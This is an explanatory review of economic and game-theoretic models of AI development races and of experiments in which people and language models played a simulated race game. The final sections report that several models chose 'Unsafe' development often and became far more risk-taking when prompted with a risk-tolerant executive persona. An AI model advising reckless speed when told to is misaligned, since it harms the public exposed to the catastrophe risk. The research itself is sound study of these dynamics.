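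Both papers find that teams that don't know their own capabilities are at least as safe as teams that each know only their own. They disagree about whether sharing this information with rivals makes teams safer, which depends on how reliably a small lead wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect early research in a new field to be unpredictable and the last stage of a race to be decisive. If so, companies should reveal their progress early and keep it private near the end, when a government would most like to know it.

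Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented the rush. The example shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but not that the Americans made their missiles less safe to build them faster.

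Publishing research is different from revealing how good it is. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would share one frontier and none could get ahead. Each would face all the risk that its own research added, so the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals, whom the model excludes.

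A rival's release can also reveal whether the technology is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar systems that can release now or test privately and release later. The advantage of going first can make both release too early. But if private testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to wait and let the other take the risk, so fewer firms release early than would be best for the two together. This restrains competition only if the first mistake is survivable. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which excludes the disasters that most worry the other modellers.

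### When the loser's system is dangerous too

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That suits a race in which the first powerful AI ends all other projects, but not one in which several companies keep running similar systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. With two teams, enmity of 1, *µ* of 1, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's level counts and 0.25 when both count equally, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Teams choose less safety in the second case because their precautions slow them down just as much, but each team's precautions provide only half of the overall safety.

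*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone. Each player chooses how tightly to restrain its own AI. Looser restraint makes the AI stronger in the contest, but beyond an unknown point, the same for all players, it triggers a catastrophe that they all suffer. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore weakens itself without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, at a level determined by the player that most wants to win.

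Even players who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win may accept a high risk of it. In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If a player 10% stronger than its rival has odds of winning of about 4 to 3, the two players accept a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage raises the odds to about 17 to 1, they accept a 42% chance. These are the lowest risks possible in equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for both players to use no restraint, since neither could make the world safer by restraining itself alone.

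### Whether more competitors make it worse

More teams usually mean more danger in the original model. With enmity of 1 and *µ* of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% if nobody knows any capabilities, from 33% to 67% if each team knows its own, and from 42% to 67% if capabilities are public. The exception is when capabilities are private and ability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five is seldom weak enough to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help.

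Polborn, by contrast, finds that the risk is highest with two developers. A single developer would be safer, and each rival beyond the second makes the outcome safer or leaves it unchanged. In the example with a 7% risk for two players, the risk for five is below 5%. With more rivals, a player is less likely to win by being slightly more reckless, so it gains less from trying, but a catastrophe would harm it nearly as much. The result holds as long as no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. It implies that merging three firms into two could increase the danger.

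A year later, Polborn reached a different answer with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

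Gan's calculation helps explain why these results differ. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own computing power, so new entrants don't take resources from existing labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan first assumes that extra labs add no danger unless they make the industry go faster. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more labs enter, much as Polborn found. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because there are more systems that can fail.

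Polborn's model assumes that all companies' systems are safe or unsafe together, so a fifth company as reckless as the other four adds no danger. This assumption is reasonable if the companies train their systems by nearly the same method and that method has one fatal flaw. But if each company can make its own fatal mistake, every additional company adds another chance of disaster, even when competition makes each of them slightly more careful.

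### Computing power and subsidies

A government can influence what firms pay for *compute*, the computing power that AI development requires, even if it cannot choose how many firms compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*, where *X*ₚ is the compute it spends on performance, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that its system avoids disaster are *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*), where *X*ₛ is the compute it spends on safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is at safety and performance respectively, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results of each grow with more compute. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

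When the firms are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and more dangerous if *θ* is smaller. For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and cheaper compute leads a firm to double its spending on both tasks. If *θ* is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29%, because the more powerful system needs more safety work than the firm has added. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. A tax on chips could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on *θ*, which nobody has measured well for advanced AI.

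The exponent also allows the model to drop the original assumption that each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be zero or negative, so that better performance makes safety no harder to achieve, or even makes it easier. They suggest that driverless cars may be like this, since customers won't buy a car that drives well but crashes. The firm still has to pay for the compute used in safety work.

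Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can make AGI more or less safe, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, they can also make it safer, especially when there are few firms, because each firm then has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

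A government could also subsidise compute for only one firm. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero. The other firms can no longer compete, so the favoured firm can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being a fixed size. If a more powerful system were worth more to the firm even without a rival, the firm would still have a reason to hurry.

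Smaller subsidies are harder to get right. When safety greatly reduces performance, subsidizing the stronger firm is better than subsidizing the weaker one, because it widens the stronger firm's lead and lets it take more care. This agrees with the original model, where the leader's safety rises with Δ. But if safety reduces performance enough, it is better to subsidize neither firm.

Subsidizing the more safety-conscious firm can make a race less safe. Suppose one firm is more careful because it would suffer more than the other from a disaster. A subsidy to the careful firm puts the reckless one further behind, and the reckless one cuts its precautions to keep up. A subsidy to the reckless firm gives it room to take more care, and its careful rival is less inclined to respond by cutting corners. In one example, where the careful firm would lose twice as much in a disaster, halving the reckless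 firm's compute price produced a safer outcome than halving the careful firm's, at every value of *θ* that Jensen and colleagues show. When they made safety work more productive and performance work less so, the careful firm became the better one to subsidize at high values of *θ*.

The obvious policy is more reliable when the firms disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If one firm thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the other firm, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held in all of them. They didn't prove that any of these patterns hold in general.

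## Mathematical models of a race that unfolds over time

Unlike one-shot models, models that include time let firms respond to a rival's moves and to the progress of safety research, which makes restraint more likely. In these models, firms that care only about profit may hold back without outside enforcement if the danger is large enough and each firm can see what the other is doing.

### When two firms would both rather slow down

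In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing). A firm that races for two years adds two units to its capability. The *capability frontier* is the leading firm's capability. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds it.

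No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, which is the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but the calculations are simplest if it is a constant *λ*. *Pacing* means holding the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. In this model, a pacing firm's capabilities stay at the threshold and grow at speed *g*.

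A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's capability at the smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no hazard. For firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, and that discount future profit at rate *r*, the two courses are worth these multiples of current annual profit:

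Pacing: 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

Racing: 1 / [*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

Suppose *α* is 0.30, *β* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.5. Profits then grow at 10% a year if both firms race and at 5% if both pace, so both do better by pacing once the hazard exceeds 5% a year. With a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing 7.7.

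This cutoff reflects only the firms' own interests, because in the model a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. At a hazard just below 5%, both firms would rather race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be almost 40%. A firm that also counted the harm to other people would want to pace at a lower hazard.

### Racing and pacing as equilibria

Two firms that both prefer pacing may still race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This outcome can change if the firms can respond to each other over time. If one firm breaks away, its rival sees this at once and races too, so the first firm gains no lead and ends up in a mutual race, which it considers worse than pacing. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium once the hazard reaches the level at which both firms prefer it, which is 5% in the example.

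Racing remains an equilibrium at much higher hazards. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because its rival will advance the frontier anyway. Only a leader can reduce it, by pacing until the rival catches up. While pacing, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* a year and avoids the hazard *λ*. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether it races or paces, so *β* doesn't affect the choice. Racing at every moment therefore stops being an equilibrium only when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 15% a year in the example.

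| Hazard per year in the example | What both firms prefer | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing | Only pacing |

In the middle region, the firms face something like a stag hunt. Each will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race. The firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium.

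The table covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. The results change if firms can also base their choices on the past. With a hazard of 8% in the example, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing, so cooperation that raises profits can still be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, at low hazards, firms must race in every equilibrium only if they discount the future heavily. In the example, the discount rate would have to exceed 125% a year.

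Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 5% to 2% and the other from 15% to 6%. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

The firms also have to pause early enough. Once the frontier is above the threshold, existing systems remain hazardous during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years, but both would prefer to race if safety research needed longer.

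### What secrecy changes

These results require each firm to see the other's progress immediately, but AI companies often have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival, unaware, continues to pace. When the rival finds out, it can't catch up by racing too, because both firms have the same top speed. In the example, each year of secret racing produces a lasting lead equal to six months of development at full speed.

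Pacing can withstand a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers, the longest delay it can withstand is about six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and three years at 8%. At 15% or more, it can withstand any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the hazard is barely high enough for the firms to prefer pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. Their calculation assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor risk until release. This leaves out one danger of secrecy, since a company that uses a hidden model for its own research may create a risk long before its rivals learn the model exists.

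However, more transparency doesn't always help. The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from advancing, even when the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

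If each firm is very slow to detect that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. If detection is faster but still imperfect, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second because it can gain on its rival while waiting to confirm that the rival has stopped.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is not a fanatic that will never stop. When the hazard is high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did, low trust makes every equilibrium end in disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or never stop. Slightly faster detection can then make an early stop impossible, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Only much faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

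### A calibrated race among three labs

Fudenberg and Koh's work shows when restraint is possible but doesn't estimate how much it would reduce the danger. Gan calculates this for a *takeoff period* that begins when AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, customers and safety research, which gets a fixed 5%. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. However, it also spends longer with dangerous models.

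The labs hurry for two reasons. They are competing for the commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three own (the hazard externality).

Gan measures both forces by asking how much one more month would have to improve safety before a lab accepted the delay. Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every lab at once, a month's delay reduces the labs' expected payoff by 0.25% because their profits come later. It doesn't change any lab's chance of winning the prize. The labs therefore accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period by at least 0.25 percentage points.

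A lab that delays alone loses another 2.5% because it falls behind in the contest. Its rivals also bear two thirds of the loss that its speed causes. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if it removes at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points of hazard, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
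|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A lab that spends only 0.06% of its computing power on research can still do a substantial amount, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of the lab's computing power is more than its total at the start.

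Gan can remove the two forces, the prize and the externality, in either order. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing and the externality for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, and the prize's average share of the extra risk falls to 44%.

The model's main inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* offers these numbers "for the sake of example", and the project says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward an early arrival to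 make this their best choice. The model therefore takes the 18-month race as given and calculates how much a common rule would slow it.

The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety research is assumed to achieve. In the calibration, a year of safety research reduces the hazard from every later level of capability by about 64%. Gan chose this rate to fit the AI Futures Project's guess that a legal cap on each company's risk could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, and treated the cap as a 12-month pause. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Someone who expects current methods of alignment research to fail should therefore expect much less benefit from the same delay.

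### Partial measures and the White House accord

One lab achieves much less by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. The rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. When the prize is small enough, rivals speed up if one lab slows down a little.

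A rule that requires more safety work but sets no speed limit is also less effective than it seems. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers that chance to 4.1%.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much real labs would speed up. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research has none left for customers. This doesn't lower the payoff of labs in the model, because the payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff period. A real lab that needed the revenue would have to reserve some computing power for customers, leaving less for capability research.

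More productive safety research has a similar side effect, because labs respond to it by going faster. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. When the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

Publishing every capability finding immediately is the only alternative in Gan's model that slows the labs to the same pace as the common rule. But the hazard in the model is losing control of AI, so this result does not account for people deliberately misusing the published findings.

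Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Making the audits compulsory wouldn't change this prediction. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but only within the limits calculated for a 25% safety share. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

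Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a promise can hold. The results differ because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it can't speed up in response to a lab that cheats. Gan lists this among the model's limits. The accord contains no promise about speed for the labs to enforce, so the prediction that it won't slow the race is more secure than the prediction that any voluntary speed limit would fail. Its audits might make pacing easier if they let rivals see each other's internal progress, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

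### Waiting to learn

A developer can also reduce the danger by waiting until it understands a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two rival states. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology to win a lasting advantage. If it goes ahead, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt both states. Waiting gives a state a chance to learn more, but its rival may act first.

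A safety improvement can increase the overall danger in this model. In one example, neither state uses its most powerful version if the chance of it causing a disaster is above about 20%, and both always use it if the chance is below about 17%. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to take a risk they had been avoiding, much like the single developer in the dangerous valley. If the states are such bitter rivals that they would use the powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the danger.

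In the one-shot model with public capabilities, a small lead is dangerous because the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the greatest danger can instead come from a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning. In one of their illustrations, such a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster with the best technology it has. If it caught up, it would understand the technology better and could achieve the same performance with a 1% chance of disaster. Helping it catch up could therefore make the race safer.

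The opposite holds if the trailing state doesn't much mind losing or has little chance of winning. It then waits, and becomes dangerous only as it catches up. Someone who wanted to make a race safer by helping the weaker side would first need to know which case applied. Reducing enmity is more reliable, since in this model it never increases the danger. Stafford and colleagues base these comparisons on the safest available equilibrium, so states that failed to coordinate on it could face more danger than the results suggest.

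### Developers that copy success

Evolutionary models assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculate their best choice as in the models so far. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers that meet in races of many rounds. A safe developer accepts a small reduction in its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids this reduction and moves at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

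When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore do better if both were safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, that is, when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Imitation favours safety only at a higher level of risk. Suppose half of a developer's opponents are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, for an average of a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for an average of three quarters. It also finishes *s* times as fast, but loses its winnings with probability *p*. Safe developers therefore do better on average only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

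For an unsafe developer that is 50% faster, the two cutoffs are risks of 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all developers would be better off if all were safe. At a risk of 60%, for example, two unsafe developers each earn about 60% of what two safe ones would. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that safe behaviour spreads. The range between the cutoffs widens with more developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

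In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues also find cases in which a regulator should encourage more risk-taking. In short races with *p* below 33%, unsafe behaviour spreads without encouragement and leaves the developers better off, so punishing it would reduce welfare.

These models measure welfare as the developers' average gains. Even when Han and colleagues let a disaster spread, it spreads only to the other participants in the race. A 30% chance of disaster might be acceptable for a product whose failure ruins only its maker, but not for a system that could kill people who had no part in the race. Including those people in the calculation would shrink, and could eliminate, the range in which unsafe development counts as good for society.

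A regulator may also not know how large the risk is, and so can't tell whether to punish unsafe behaviour. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this. Two developers can agree before a race to be safe, and if one breaks the agreement, its opponent or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. Developers that never agreed can take risks without punishment, but many otherwise safe developers will then act unsafely when racing against them.

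In short races, this arrangement produces more safety than punishment alone when the risk is moderate, and it leaves developers free to take risks when the risk is low. It works because the promise is binding. It also requires someone to detect a breach and slow the offender down before the race ends, which would be difficult if developers could hide their work.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, notes that most assume the winner takes everything, and that this need not be true of AI development. The models also make assumptions about how developers behave, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has begun to test with human players.

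### The numbers that nobody has measured

In these models, a developer can generally gain from speed even when all the developers would be better off going more slowly. The models differ on whether developers can solve this problem themselves, mainly because their assumptions differ about what rivals can see and how quickly they can respond. Real AI companies fall between Gan's labs, which can't respond at all, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which respond at once. Real companies can see a rival's new product, but usually not the model the rival is training.

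The size of the hazard matters most, and estimates of it differ widely. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of almost 8% a month. For two firms with the profit rates in the earlier example, pacing would then be the only equilibrium by a wide margin. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and at that level the same two firms would race. Low risk also changes Gan's explanation of the race, because if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize for arriving early.

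Nobody has measured how quickly safety research advances compared with capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires a single number for this, *g*, but there is no agreed scale for comparing the two. Gan's model requires an estimate of how much danger a year of safety research removes from systems that don't exist yet.

The commercial inputs should be easier to estimate. Sales records could show how much a company gains from a better model, how much it loses when a rival improves, and how long an early lead lasts. But those records cover today's products, and the prize for building transformative AI could be much larger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms will tolerate a hazard proportional to the profit growth they expect from racing, so doubling that growth doubles both cutoffs.

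## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Experiments can show what people do when speed is rewarded but risky, whereas race models have to assume how developers choose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the evolutionary race models, published the most direct test, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in July 2026.

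### The race game

Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had more steps at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

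At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The race lasted nine rounds on average. These are the points a participant could expect if both people made the same choice in every round:

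| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the two players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a stag hunt, so each player does better by choosing Safe if the other does. But participants could change their choice from round to round, which makes caution harder to sustain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. That player's risk of a setback is only 10%, even when the maximum is 90%.

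### What participants chose

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was 56% in both conditions. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but these attitudes did not.

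Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. Participants in this condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference is statistically significant, but these participants played later, and 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

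The other findings come from analyses the researchers ran after the planned tests failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The clearest is that participants who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their rival were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a regression coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

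The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. In a simpler version of the regression, the ratio is 2.3. With the method that Domingos and Han preregistered, it is 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. That method allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout, so the larger estimates may partly reflect pairs of similar people rather than one person reacting to the other.

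In the full regression, people who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later, though the effect was again just short of significance.

### Falling behind

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence about the rival's last move. Domingos and Han used *interaction terms*, which let the effect of being ahead depend on what the two people had just done. Adding up their coefficients gives the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead:

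| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Being ahead was significantly associated with more caution only when both people had just chosen Safe, and even then only barely (p = 0.048). The association is not significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After an Unsafe choice, people who were ahead tended to be more willing to choose Unsafe again.

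The scoring helps explain this, because both people play the same number of rounds and the one in front must have chosen Unsafe more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners in this experiment chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. That gap doesn't show that leading made anyone bolder, since people who like taking risks end up in front, which can hide a tendency to slow down once ahead.

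The payoffs also gave people who were far behind a reason to choose Unsafe. They would probably lose the race, and losers faced no setback, so they could collect the higher round payments at almost no risk. A real company that is behind, however, may still cause a disaster with its own system.

Results from older experiments are mixed. In the tournament experiments that Domingos and Han review, people often took more risks when they had a low chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. In patent-race experiments, which measure how much people invest to get ahead, the person behind often invests less. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave some players a head start, so that position didn't depend on a player's own earlier choices. Players invested most when level, less when leading and least when behind. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with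 uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close, contrary to the theory he was testing.

These results are compatible because a follower in a patent race has to spend money to catch up, and will probably lose it, while a follower in the AI race game can speed up for free. A real AI company that has fallen behind may be more tempted to take risks if it can catch up by skipping tests than if it has to buy more computing power.

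Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo, in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Pairs who started the race level were more likely to cooperate than pairs who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, with copies of the same model playing both companies. They then compared the models' choices with those of the human participants, and calculated which features of the race best predicted each Unsafe choice after the first round.

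| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress, but weakly |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
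| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of choices and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human participants. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two of these patterns, both of which began with a round in which both companies chose Safe. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did on average, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its choices.

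Some models responded to the risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to the strategy that earns the most points when both players make the same choices. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% of the time at the highest, while GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

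Instructions made an even larger difference. In a separate test, the researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using six versions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-tolerant raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story raised the model's rate of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. The seven models in the table may understand the game better, but some of their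 choices could still be reactions to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these results can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

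### If AI systems advise or run companies

Human managers differ in how they respond to a race. If several companies took advice from the same model, their decisions might become more alike. This would help if the model advised caution and each company could count on the others to be careful too. If the model advised speed, the whole industry might take the same risk at once.

A careful model also wouldn't free a company from competitive pressure, because managers who wanted to go faster could tell it to accept more risk. The test with executives suggests that the model would probably comply.

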